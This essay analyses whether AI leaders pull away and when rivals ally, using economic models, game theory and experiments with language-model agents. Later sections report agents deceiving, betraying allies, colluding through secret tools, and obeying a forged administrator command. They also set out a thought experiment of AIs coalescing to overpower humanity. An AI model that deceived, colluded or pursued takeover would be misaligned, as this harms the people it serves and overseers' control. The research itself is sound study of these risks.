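Public benchmark scores can also make followers look stronger than they are. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Epoch thinks this may be because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

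### Could a secretive leader pull away?

In the data so far, followers have kept up. The argument that leads will grow is mostly about what happens when AI greatly speeds up progress. Kokotajlo made an early version of it in the 2019 post that he later said contained a big mistake. He presented it as an argument by analogy, and at best one argument among many. It is still useful because people who replied to the post pointed out what a leader would need to pull further ahead.

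He was responding to the view that no single project could produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, when a country thirty years ahead of the others would have had an enormous advantage. If AI makes innovation ten times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and if it makes innovation a hundred times as fast, a lead of about four months would be enough. He thought spying and leaks would speed up less because they depend partly on people, who still need time to win trust or change sides.

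In his toy model, the leader can increase its lead without out-inventing everyone else, because it can use their ideas as well as its own. Suppose ten laboratories have ten ideas a year each. Nine share or sell their ideas, and the tenth keeps its own secret. Each of the nine can then use 90 ideas a year, and the tenth can use 100. If research speeds up in proportion to the ideas available, the secretive laboratory works 11 percent faster, so it produces more secret ideas and its advantage grows.

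Critics replied that companies sell access to their technology and spend the money on more research, so a laboratory that sells nothing has less to spend. If quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, each of the nine laboratories would need only 23 percent more compute than the tenth to cancel its advantage.

Kokotajlo answered that AI projects can run for years on investors' money. But if AI were making the whole economy grow very fast, investors in a project with no sales would soon be poor compared with those who had invested in the boom. He accepted that this was a real problem for a private company. A government could avoid it by taxing the booming economy and using the money to fund a secret project.

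A simpler way to avoid choosing between secrecy and income also came up in the discussion. A company can sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI companies do much the same today, charging for access to their models while keeping the parameters secret. But rivals can use the answers they sell to train their own models, a practice called distillation. This matters more to the argument than it seemed to in 2019, because the more answers a company sells, the more training material its rivals can get.

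### RAND's model of a growing lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (February 2026), by Tobias Sytsma of the American research organisation RAND, models two economies competing over artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can fully replace human labour. The model tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its technology, how widely it uses that technology, its computing hardware and, in some versions, its capital. The lead can grow because better technology leads to wider use, experience from that use improves the technology, and the income pays for more hardware. The spread of technology to the rival and delays in building up capital counteract this growth.

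A version with a single gap is enough to show why there is a threshold. Let $x_0$ be the gap at the start, $f$ the rate at which feedback widens it and $d$ the rate at which diffusion closes it. After $t$ years the gap is

$$x(t)=x_0\,e^{(f-d)t}$$

If feedback widens a 12-point gap at a rate of 50 percent a year and diffusion narrows it at 30 percent, the gap is 33 points after five years. If the two rates are swapped, it is about 4 points. A modest change in either rate can therefore decide whether a lead disappears or becomes dominant. The initial size of the lead doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks.

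Nobody knows the real rates, so Sytsma ran 4,000 combinations of assumptions. He defined a decisive economic advantage as an income gap of 100 to 1 that is still growing. Between 40 and 60 percent of the runs produced one, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital adjusted. In 96 percent of those runs, better AI was directly speeding up AI progress. The median time to reach a decisive advantage was about ten years, though some runs took as little as three.

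A leader got there through accumulation alone, without AI accelerating its own development, in only 82 of the 4,000 runs. This took longer, with a median of 14.5 years, and almost always happened because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware. It could work even if the technology spread fairly freely. *Decisive Economic Advantage* says of R1 that efficiency can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in infrastructure and use.

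The follower can sometimes prevent this. Sytsma tested a response that slows the leader's research and restricts its ability to expand. When the follower acted at an income gap of 5 to 1, the response stopped more than 90 percent of the leads from accumulation, but only 12 percent of those in which AI was accelerating AI. Weak early measures worked better than strong late ones.

The 40 to 60 percent is a share of the combinations of assumptions Sytsma tried, not the probability of such an outcome, and different ranges of assumptions would give a different share. To get from equal incomes to 100 to 1 in ten years, the ratio would have to rise by 58 percent every year. The model also assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it, and it leaves out third parties who might help the follower. I mainly conclude that reinvestment alone rarely produced a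 runaway lead, and that the outcome depends almost entirely on how much AI speeds up AI research.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The evidence that this is happening comes largely from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic says that one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and that the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other helpers for eight days and produced a system that runs on a laptop. The company also reports that the model scored 69.9 percent on a demanding programming benchmark, up from 56.3 percent for Fable 5.1. These are a company's figures about its own product, and the operating system is a single project that it chose to publicise. Programming is only part of AI research, which also involves deciding what to try and judging whether it worked. Hong's finding that the same model fell short of Epoch's standard for employees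 is another reason to be cautious about the demonstration.

Even if AI speeds up research a great deal, it won't necessarily help the leader more than its rivals. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public, so competitors can use it too, unless the terms of sale forbid it. The leader gains an advantage from the months when only its own staff can use a new model, and from having more chips to run it on.

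Suppose two labs go through the same stages, one six months behind the other, and neither can use the other's AI. Each improvement speeds up research, so the first doubling of capability takes twelve months, the next six, then three, then one and a half.

| Month | Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
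| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

The laggard is six months behind in every row, but the leader goes from 1.4 times as capable as the laggard to almost five times. A lead can therefore stay the same in months while it grows in capability. The months may matter more to a company worried about losing customers for half a year, while a state that fears a rival's decisive strategic advantage has more reason to worry about the capability ratio.

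Followers are likely to keep up as long as copying is quick compared with research and the leader sells them its best tools. The leader is likely to pull away if its AI does most of the research, outsiders can't use that AI, and copying still takes as long as it does now. If research became ten times as fast, as in Gan's calibration, a six-month lag would equal five years of research at today's pace. Compute would also matter more, because a lab with ten times the chips could run roughly ten times as many AI researchers.

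Epoch's lag of three or four months does not yet suggest that the leader is pulling away, but a lag in months could stay flat even if the leader were. The gap in points would be a better warning. It was about 7 in the October 2025 estimate and 8 in the first five months of 2026, but the newer figure has a margin of error from 7 to 11, so it is too early to tell whether the gap is growing.

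## When does it pay weaker competitors to unite against the strongest?

A laggard that can't catch the leader alone may still be able to stop it with help. Whether it should look for allies depends on how much they would improve its chances, and on what the allies would do to each other once the leader was stopped.

### The three-person duel

The truel, or three-person duel, is an old puzzle in game theory about this question. In the version on the puzzle site Futility Closet (2010), Red hits his target one time in three, Black two times in three, and Gray every time. They take turns in that order until only one is alive.

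Red should fire his first shot into the air. If he killed Black, Gray would kill Red with the next shot. If he killed Gray, Black would shoot first in the remaining duel and win six times out of seven. If Red misses on purpose, Black has to aim at Gray, because Gray would otherwise shoot Black, the more dangerous of his two opponents. Red then gets the first shot at whoever survives.

The mathematician Thomas Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, gives the formula for a duel between two people. If the one who shoots first has hit rate $x$ and the other has hit rate $y$, the first wins with probability

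$$f(x,y)=\frac{x}{x+y-xy}$$

Black kills Gray two times in three, and Red then wins his duel with Black with probability $f(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)=\tfrac37$. One time in three Black misses, Gray kills Black, and Red has a single shot at Gray. The chances of survival are therefore

$$\text{Red: }\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac37+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{25}{63}\approx 40\%$$

$$\text{Black: }\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac{8}{21}\approx 38\%$$

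$$\text{Gray: }\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac29\approx 22\%$$

Red would have survived only 31 percent of the time if he had aimed his first shot at Gray, and 26 percent if he had aimed at Black. Red and Black make no agreement. Black shoots at Gray to save himself, and Red benefits without taking part.

Gray does badly only because he shoots last. If he shoots first, he kills Black. Red then has one shot at him, and if Red misses, Gray kills Red too, so Gray survives two times in three and Red one time in three. A leader that can disable its most dangerous rival before anyone else can act therefore has much less to fear from the others.

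Ferguson also describes a version in which the next shooter is chosen at random and each player aims at the stronger of his two opponents. With the same hit rates, Gray survives 37.5 percent of the time, Black 33 percent and Red 29 percent. But with hit rates of 80, 60 and 40 percent, the order reverses, and the best shot survives only 30 percent of the time. The paper *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* finds the same pattern in earlier results, where the weakest player is usually the most likely to survive unless the three differ dramatically in skill.

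In another variation, the players choose their hit rates one after another before the shooting starts. The first chooses 50 percent, the second 100 percent, and the third slightly less than 50 percent. The third player has the best chance of surviving, 42 percent, compared with 33 percent for the second player, who never misses. An AI company that expects its rivals to turn on whoever is ahead has a similar reason to stay in second place, or at least appear to.

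### How much an alliance adds

In the duel, Red and Black can't combine their guns into a better one. AI companies can pool chips, staff and findings, and how much this helps them depends on the contest success function, the formula that turns strength into a chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, distinguished functions that depend on the ratio of the two sides' resources from functions that depend on the difference between them. Roussel and colleagues' formula for the frontrunner's chance is of the second kind. In the most common function of the first kind, competitor $i$ with strength $y_i$ wins with probability

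$$P_i=\frac{y_i^{\,m}}{y_1^{\,m}+y_2^{\,m}+\dots+y_n^{\,m}}$$

The exponent $m$ determines how much an advantage in strength counts. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three laboratories from the earlier example, have strengths of 5, 3 and 3. If Birch and Cedar form an alliance, their combined strength is 6. If the alliance wins, they compete with each other for the prize at even odds.

| Exponent $m$ | Alder against separate rivals | Alder against the alliance | Each rival alone | Each rival in the alliance |
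|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 39% | 48% | 30% | 26% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 58% | 41% | 21% | 30% |
| 3 | 70% | 37% | 15% | 32% |

When chances are proportional to strength ($m=1$), the alliance doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. Alder wins 5 times out of 11 whether it faces one opponent of strength 6 or two of strength 3. Economists call this the paradox of alliance formation, according to Bloch's (2010) survey of the theory, *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*. When chances are proportional to the square of strength, the alliance lowers Alder's chance from 25/43 (58%) to 25/61 (41%), and each ally's chance rises by about nine percentage points.

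*On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998) proves a general version for three players. Two of them will form an alliance against the third if and only if the contest has increasing returns, meaning that their combined strength counts for more than their separate strengths added together. Skaperdas also found that the weaker players tend to unite against the strongest. The example with squared strengths shows why. If Birch joined Alder, they would beat Cedar 88 percent of the time, but Birch would then have to face Alder. Its overall chance of winning would be 23 percent, compared with 30 percent if it joined Cedar.

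With four players, alliances can form in stages. Bloch describes a model in which the three weaker players unite against the strongest if that player is stronger than the two weakest combined. If they win, the two weakest unite against their former ally, which gives that ally a reason to hesitate to join the first alliance.

### Sharing findings or sharing chips

Nobody has measured the exponent for AI, but some earlier assumptions imply a value. If breakthroughs arrive at random and, as Gan assumes, four times the research compute only doubles their pace, the exponent for compute is one half. Birch and Cedar would then help Alder by pooling their chips in a single project, because two small laboratories make more breakthroughs than one with the same total compute.

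Two laggards could do better by sharing their discoveries than by merging or working alone. In the basic race from earlier, one of them wins 37 percent of the time if they work separately. If they merge into one laboratory with twice the compute, it wins 34 percent of the time. If they stay separate but tell each other about every breakthrough, one of them wins 44 percent of the time, because a discovery by either moves both forward. Sharing raises each laggard's chance of winning from about 19 to 22 percent.

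Merging makes more sense if neither laggard can afford a large enough training run. An extreme case is a contest that the biggest spender always wins. Bloch reports that two weak players with limited budgets expect to gain nothing from such a contest if they compete separately. If they pool their budgets and can outspend the leader, they can end up better off than the leader.

Allies also gain more when they bring different things, such as when Birch has chips and Cedar has researchers. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) found that meaningful alliances form only when the allies' efforts complement each other moderately. They don't form if one ally's effort can easily replace the other's, or if each is nearly useless without the other.

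### Leaving the work to the other ally

All these figures are based on the assumption that allies try as hard as they would alone. But each ally bears the full burden of its own effort and gets only part of the benefit, so it would prefer to let the other do the work, which economists call free riding.

Suppose three players compete for a prize of 450 points, and their chances of winning are proportional to the points they spend. If all three compete separately, each spends 100 points, wins a third of the time and comes out 50 points ahead on average. Now suppose two of them form an alliance and agree to split the prize equally. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) calculates that the allies would then spend only 50 points between them, while the third player would still spend 100. The alliance wins a third of the time, and if both allies spend the same amount, each still comes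 out 50 points ahead on average. The outsider's average gain rises from 50 points to 200.

If the allies expect to fight each other for the prize afterwards, they spend even less on beating the outsider. Each would spend 112.5 points on the second fight and win it half the time, so beating the outsider is worth only 112.5 points on average to each ally. Together they spend 18 points against the outsider's 72 and win one time in five. Each ally's average gain falls to 13.5 points.

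Ke and colleagues tested these predictions with students in Munich. The allies spent much more than the theory predicts, and about as much when they would have to fight each other over the prize as when they were sure of an equal split. Free riding may therefore do less damage than the theory suggests. Loyalty might explain the extra spending, but people in contest experiments generally spend more than they should if they only want money, perhaps because they enjoy winning. Once the outsider had lost, the former allies fought each other about as hard as strangers did.

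The experimenters had assigned those alliances. *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) found some evidence that people tried harder in an alliance they had chosen. But when players could choose, the weakly motivated looked for allies to do the work for them, while the strongly motivated preferred to stand alone. An AI company that offers to join forces may therefore be hoping to contribute little. NATO has a related problem, since the United States bears a disproportionate share of the cost.

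Garfinkel (2004) argues that free riding can be a reason to form an alliance even without increasing returns. In the 450-point example, the allies' combined chance of winning is half what it would be if they competed separately, but they spend 50 points in total instead of 200, so they are no worse off overall. That saving matters little to competitors who fear that the leader will dominate them, because they care much more about who wins than about how much they spend.

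### Dividing the prize

An alliance can also break up over what happens after it wins. In the same 450-point contest, splitting the prize equally gives each ally 225 points, while fighting over it gives each an average of only 112.5, after subtracting the points lost in the fight. Sensible allies should therefore split the prize.

In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), allies who won could split the prize peacefully or fight each other for it. When the peaceful split was unequal, the ally with the smaller share often chose to fight, even though this reduced its own expected earnings. The allies expected this and put less effort into beating the outsider. They were also more likely to fight each other if one had contributed much more than the other.

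In one version, the allies made nonbinding announcements before the contest about whether they intended to share the prize peacefully. Most said they would, but they fought just as often as without the announcements. An alliance between Birch and Cedar could easily have both problems, since Birch would bring the better system and would probably ask for more of the prize.

History has many examples of victorious allies turning on each other, and Ke and colleagues mention several. The members of both Roman triumvirates became enemies soon after taking power together. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939, and less than two years later Germany attacked the Soviet Union. The alliance that defeated Germany then broke up as the Cold War began.

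### When the leader makes an offer

The leader can ally with one of its rivals before they unite against it. In the example with squared strengths, Alder and Birch together would beat Cedar 88 percent of the time. If Alder promised Birch 40 percent of the prize if they won, Birch would get 35 percent on average, more than the 30 percent it would get by allying with Cedar. Alder would average 53 percent, compared with 41 percent against an alliance of Birch and Cedar.

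Birch has good reason to doubt Alder's promise. Once Cedar is out of the way, Alder could break the bargain and fight Birch for the whole prize, with a 74 percent chance of winning. In this example, the commitment problem helps hold the alliance against the leader together, because Birch should stay with Cedar unless it can believe Alder's promise.

If all promises were binding, Cedar would have reason to outbid Alder, because it would have only a 12 percent chance if Alder and Birch joined forces against it. Cedar could offer Birch up to 47 percent of the prize on average and still be no worse off than if Birch refused. Alder could also offer up to 47 percent. Because each can match the other's offers, Birch gains from the bidding, and it is impossible to say which alliance will form.

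Bloch describes a model of the balance of power by the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook, in which this kind of bidding protects countries from destruction. Any group that holds at least half of all resources can take the rest by force. A country survives if it belongs to some winning group that could not win without it. With strengths of 5, 3 and 3, any two countries can beat the third, so all three are needed and all three survive. With strengths of 3, 3, 3 and 1, any two of the larger countries can win without the smallest, so no group depends on it and the others can divide it up. A very weak laggard in AI may likewise have nothing to offer an alliance in return for protection.

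### What states have done

According to balance-of-power theory, states form alliances to stop any one of them from dominating. The historical record is mixed. European states formed a series of coalitions against Napoleon. Several collapsed when members made peace with France separately, but a later one defeated him. In ancient China, Qin faced six major rival states that sometimes united against it. Qin broke up their alliances by making deals with individual members, and by 221 BC it had conquered all six.

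We can't use such cases to measure how often balancing works. A would-be conqueror who expects an alliance to stop him may never start a war, so historians may miss cases where balancing worked. States also tend to form alliances when they already expect trouble, so it is hard to know whether an alliance caused what followed.

Bloch cites an early count in which only 27 percent of allies fulfilled their commitments when war came. But many treaties oblige a country to help only in particular circumstances, such as an attack on its ally, so staying out of other wars doesn't break them. A later count based on what each treaty required put the figure at about 75 percent, which still means that about one ally in four failed to do what it promised.

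Penalties for breaking promises can make an alliance more reliable. In the models Bloch surveys, a state decides whether to help an ally under attack after it learns how much the war would harm it. Suppose this harm is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, where 1 is the difference between the best and the worst outcome. If the attacker would win 70 percent of the time against the ally alone and 40 percent against both, helping is worth 0.3, so the state helps when the harm is below 0.3, which is 30 percent of the time. If breaking the treaty would also do 0.4 of damage to its reputation, it helps 70 percent of the time. The attacker can work this out and may decide not to attack.

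A firm promise of help may lead an ally to provoke a conflict it would otherwise have avoided. Political scientists call this entrapment. A state that makes its promises less firm to prevent entrapment becomes less useful as an ally.

Many governments want to depend less on the leaders in AI. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argued in 2026 that their efforts could make the industry more multipolar and fragmented. Most of the developments it describes involve states strengthening their own industries rather than forming alliances. If ten countries each build a separate system, they may all remain far behind the leader.

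OpenEuroLLM is a small example of pooling resources. About twenty European companies, universities and computing centres started the project in February 2025 to build open language models together. Its budget was less than €40 million, far too little to show whether an alliance could catch a leading company.

### Alliances among AI systems

The competitors might one day be AI systems acting for themselves. In one thought experiment, there are many such systems, each with a goal incompatible with the others' goals. The AIs are stronger than humans in some ways, but humans can still defeat an AI that attacks before it is ready.

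In one scenario, an AI that defeated humanity would also become strong enough to destroy all the other AIs. As soon as one gets close to winning, the others have an urgent reason to stop it, so they help the humans do so. They do the same when the next AI tries. Humans might survive for a long time by playing the AIs off against each other.

This depends on the others noticing the attempt in time, for the same reason that Gray loses his advantage only if he shoots last, and on at least one of them being willing to bear the burden of stopping the leader. Suppose that any one AI can stop the leader alone by sacrificing a tenth of what it would lose if the leader won. Each would prefer that another did it. If they can't coordinate, game theory predicts that nobody will act about 1 percent of the time with two such AIs and about 8 percent of the time with ten, so having more potential defenders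 can make the defence slightly less reliable.

In the other scenario, a group of AIs pool their knowledge so that all of them grow faster. They destroy any AI that refuses to join, which prevents outsiders from benefiting without contributing. This scenario is much worse for humans, who would face a coordinated group that waits until it is sure to win.

The group's members still plan to destroy each other in the end. In the thought experiment, two partners have the following percentage chances of final victory, with A's listed first.

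| | B attacks A first | B waits and grows |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks B first** | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| **A waits and grows** | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each competitor does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 20 instead of the 50 it would get if neither attacked.

The numbers in the table are invented, and experiments with language-model agents are a better guide to how real systems behave. But the table is useful for working out what it would take to hold the group together. A gains only one point by attacking if B waits, so a two-point penalty for attacking would make waiting the better choice if A were certain that B would wait. If A is unsure, waiting is better only if A thinks there is less than an 11 percent chance that B will attack. With a penalty of more than 10 points, waiting would be better whatever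 B did.

It isn't clear who would impose the penalty for betrayal. Any third party strong enough to punish both members would be another AI that wanted to get rid of them. Members that grow slowly also have more reason to attack early, since their position gets worse every day. Humans could make betrayal more attractive by rewarding an AI that exposes the others.

### Could AI agents make firmer promises?

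Many of these alliances fail because no member can be sure that the others will keep their word. AI agents might give stronger guarantees than people can. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report on the dangers of interacting AI systems, defines a commitment as an agent binding itself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or would leave it much worse off. The commitment is credible if others believe the agent will follow through.

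An AI agent can follow complicated conditional instructions, such as sharing a discovery only if the partner has shared one of equal value. It could also commit to erasing confidential information, which a person can't do at will. Birch and Cedar could let an agent compare their research, report which results from each would help the other, and then erase everything else.

An agent could also, in principle, read another agent's code before agreeing to anything. If Birch can see that Cedar's agent will cooperate with any agent that cooperates with it, Birch doesn't have to rely on trust. Even without reading the code, Birch could run a copy of the agent in many simulated situations to see whether it ever breaks an agreement. Hammond and colleagues say that reading each other's code has no practical applications yet, and that nobody has studied either method among strategic agents in the real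 world.

Cedar could cheat by showing Birch one agent and using another, or by replacing the agent after signing. Modern AI systems are also so large that seeing all their parameters doesn't reveal what they will do. And an agent can guarantee only what it controls, so if Cedar's directors can switch it off, Birch still has to trust the directors. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to attract little trust by default, because they may be able to deceive others and hide what they do, and their owners can easily create or delete them.

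Some algorithms seem to cooperate without any formal commitment. Many German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing software from 2017 onwards. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which profit margins rose by 28 percent where two stations competed, and by 9 percent across all markets with more than one station. This strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude, and collusion seems to have been easier with only one rival. But the stations only had to avoid undercutting each other, not attack a leader together and then divide what it had.

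Firm commitments also bring new dangers, because an agent that can make a believable promise can also make a believable threat. Each side might rush to commit first to make the other give way, which is known as a commitment race. If Birch's agent and Cedar's agent each commit to taking at least 60 percent of the prize, they can't both get what they demand, and neither can back down. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders could no longer act. The system made the threat more credible but left little chance to stop a launch triggered by mistake.

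More credible promises would not necessarily favour the weak either. In the example with squared strengths, Birch turned down Alder's offer of 40 percent because Alder could take it back later. If Alder's agent could guarantee the offer, Cedar might face an alliance that wins 88 percent of the time.

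## Do AI agents unite against whoever is ahead?

Researchers have started to test this with language-model agents, which read a description of a situation, choose an action and then see the result. In most of the tests, the agents play board or card games, where they readily form alliances and often break them. Only one experiment measured whether hostility to an agent grows as it gets ahead. It used players' ratings of their relationships and did not measure whether they joined forces against the leader.

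To establish that AI agents unite against a leader, an experiment would have to show that they target it because it is ahead and that they coordinate against it. Cooperation alone isn't enough, since two agents may make a deal because both gain from it, or attack a third because it is next to them.

### The coalition against Germany

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The first power to own 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. In 2025, Every, a company that publishes newsletters about AI and builds AI tools, launched *AI Diplomacy*, a version for language models. Before a move, each model can send up to five messages, either privately or to everyone. All the powers then submit their orders in secret.

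In Diplomacy, each army or fleet has a strength of 1 and can lend it to another unit, including an ally's. An army can't push out an equally strong defender alone, but with one ally's support it attacks at 2 against 1 and succeeds, because the game involves no luck. The game therefore rewards alliances much more than a contest in which the chance of winning is proportional to strength.

Every entered 18 models and ran dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours. In one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, looked as if it might win. OpenAI's o3 led what Every (2025) calls a "stop Germany coalition" but secretly protected Germany from elimination. o3 changed course at the last moment and won the game itself.

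Balance-of-power theory predicts this kind of coalition. Every doesn't explain why o3 protected Germany, but an ally who hopes to win has a reason to protect it. If the coalition had destroyed Germany, one of o3's partners might have taken Germany's supply centres and become the new leader.

This is one game, which Every picked out as a highlight, so it doesn't show whether the models usually unite against a player close to winning. We would need to know how often a player got that close and how often the others combined to stop it. Other games suggest it may depend on which models are playing. Anthropic's Claude models kept choosing peace even when it meant certain defeat, so a coalition that needed them to fight might never have formed.

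### Do players turn against the one that is ahead?

Alex Duffy, who built Every's game, later helped turn it into a benchmark. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had each tested model play France in 20 games. Copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small open-weight model from Mistral, played the other six powers. The players had three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves, and the games ended no later than the game year 1925.

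After each round of negotiation, the players rated their relationships with one another on a scale from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally). The more supply centres a player owned, the worse its relationships were. The decline was steep and appeared for every model except Claude Opus 4.

This is the closest thing so far to a measurement of hostility to the leader, but it has other possible explanations. The seven powers start with 22 of the 34 supply centres, so only 12 are free to take. A power that keeps growing soon has to take centres from its neighbours, who would resent it even if it were in last place. Timing could also explain part of the pattern, because relationships start mostly neutral and become more extreme as the game goes on, and powers with many centres are more common late in the game. The opponents in the benchmark were all the same model, so the result may apply more to Devstral-Small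 than to language models in general.

Duffy and colleagues have a tool that could distinguish between these explanations. It replays one moment of a game 30 to 120 times with one thing changed. An experimenter could keep the history of attacks the same, give one power more centres, and see whether the others plan a joint attack on it. So far, Duffy and colleagues have used the tool to improve prompts (the instructions a model receives) and to study persuasion.

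A leader may also be able to avoid making enemies. In the benchmark, o3 usually built up a large military and still had good relationships with the other powers. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these relationships lowered o3's score, because a player on good terms with its neighbours may hesitate to take their territory. They therefore compared o3 with Kimi-K2, the other top performer, in games without messages. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, which is worth about three extra supply centres. With messages, its advantage was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The result fits their suspicion, but the comparison covers only two models, and Kimi-K2 may have gained more from negotiating.

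Duffy and colleagues' persuasion experiment suggests how a leader might weaken a coalition that has already formed against it. At the start, every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and the model playing Turkey was told to improve those relationships in a single round of messages. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. When Turkey's messages included a fake administrator's command to obey, the relationship ratings shifted by more than twice as much as with the best honest or dishonest argument. All the recipients were Mistral-Small, another small model, and stronger models may be harder to fool. But if a forged instruction can make an agent change sides, a leader could break up an alliance without offering its members anything.

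### Can allies rely on each other?

An alliance against the leader also needs members who keep their promises. Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models over eight games each and used two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether the next orders matched them. The table shows the share each model broke.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
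| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

The models kept promises to stay out of a conflict fairly reliably but often broke promises to help in one, and stopping a leader depends mostly on promises to help. If two players as reliable as Gemini-2.5-Flash promise each other a joint attack, and each keeps its word independently of the other, both will follow through only 16 percent of the time. Both would keep a promise of neutrality 80 percent of the time.

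Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders in the benchmark were invalid. A promise to attack also requires one particular order at the right time, while a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing. The judges were only moderately reliable, with different settings of the same judge agreeing 84 percent of the time in a check on 50 messages.

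Lech Mazur, who publishes games between language models under the name lechmazur, has seen similar behaviour. In his *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark*, players talk and then each choose to move 1, 3 or 5 steps, but players who choose the same number don't move. Over thousands of matches, he reports, large frontier models "charm first, then knife their partners late". Betraying a partner late in the race is different from blocking the leader, which a laggard could do by choosing the same number. The laggard would then stand still too while any other player moved on, so each laggard has a reason to leave the blocking to someone else. Mazur lists whether temporary alliances ever last as an open question.

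In Mazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark*, which resembles the television show *Survivor*, eight models talk in public and in private, form alliances and anonymously vote each other out until a jury decides the winner. According to SourcePulse's *elimination_game by lechmazur*, the benchmark records how often models betray their partners as well as how often they win. It therefore measures loyalty rather than hostility to the strongest player. Anand's *A Game of Bots* gives an example from the logs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept an alliance secret while publicly misleading another player to influence its vote. Anand found his examples by asking a language model to pick the scariest messages from a sample, so they show that such behavior is possible but not how common it is.

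### The cost of having no allies

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent loses when it can't negotiate. In a game based on Risk, four players compete for 12 territories. Each player's secret objective is to conquer two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. Once a turn, a player can start a private conversation with an opponent. Players can also send troops to help an opponent, and deals aren't binding. O'Neill and colleagues ran more than 1,100 games with six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, including 82 in which a person played against three agents.

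They then changed one agent at a time and had it play against unchanged opponents from 162 starting positions. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect.

| Change to one agent | Its win rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Instructed to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% | 0.10 |
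| Instructed to bargain harder | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Instructed to seek more military support | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Instructed to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

An agent that couldn't negotiate won a little over half as often as before. Its three opponents could still negotiate with each other, so the drop shows how much being left out hurts an agent. If nobody could negotiate, somebody would still win, so the average win rate need not fall. Similarly, an agent instructed to deceive gained at the expense of three opponents who weren't, so the agents couldn't all gain by lying more.

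The evidence about having a single partner is weaker. The drop to 16.7 percent could be due to chance, and the agents only partly followed the instruction: the average number of opponents they approached fell only from 1.51 to 1.20. They kept 77 percent of their agreements, up from 71 percent. An agent that sticks with one partner may therefore become more reliable but less able to switch sides when that would help it win.

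None of this shows whether the agents united against a leader. The rules would have made that difficult, because players see only the territories they own or border and don't know each other's objectives. An agent could be one move from victory without its opponents knowing. AI companies face a similar problem when a rival keeps its best model secret.

The agents' generosity also suggests that they didn't choose partners very carefully. They reached a deal in 94 percent of their negotiations, and promised military support about six times as often per deal as human players did. The humans won 41.5 percent of their games, while the average agent won 22.0 percent from the same positions. An agent that agrees to almost every proposal may help the leader as well as the leader's rivals.

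Other games suggest that agents cooperate more than their own interests require. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents played one game about sharing a network and another in which competing firms decide how much to produce. When the prompts described several rounds and a chance for everyone to gain, the agents tended to cooperate instead of settling into an equilibrium. Competing firms that cooperate this way are colluding, because they can all earn more by producing less and keeping prices high. Such collusion doesn't require a common enemy, and the largest firm can take part.

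### Secret partners

Some agents will also join a secret alliance when offered the means. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, used a four-player card game called Liar's Bar. A player puts down one to three cards and claims they match a target card, and the next player can challenge the claim. Whoever loses a challenge faces a higher risk of elimination. Before playing, an agent could accept one of two secret tools, either a private channel to a partner of its choice or strategic hints for the two of them. The partner also had to agree, and the offer described the tool as unfair to the other players.

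Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the private channel and the hints, at least 98 percent of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused. When the offer described the same private access but did not mention unfairness, both often accepted too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time.

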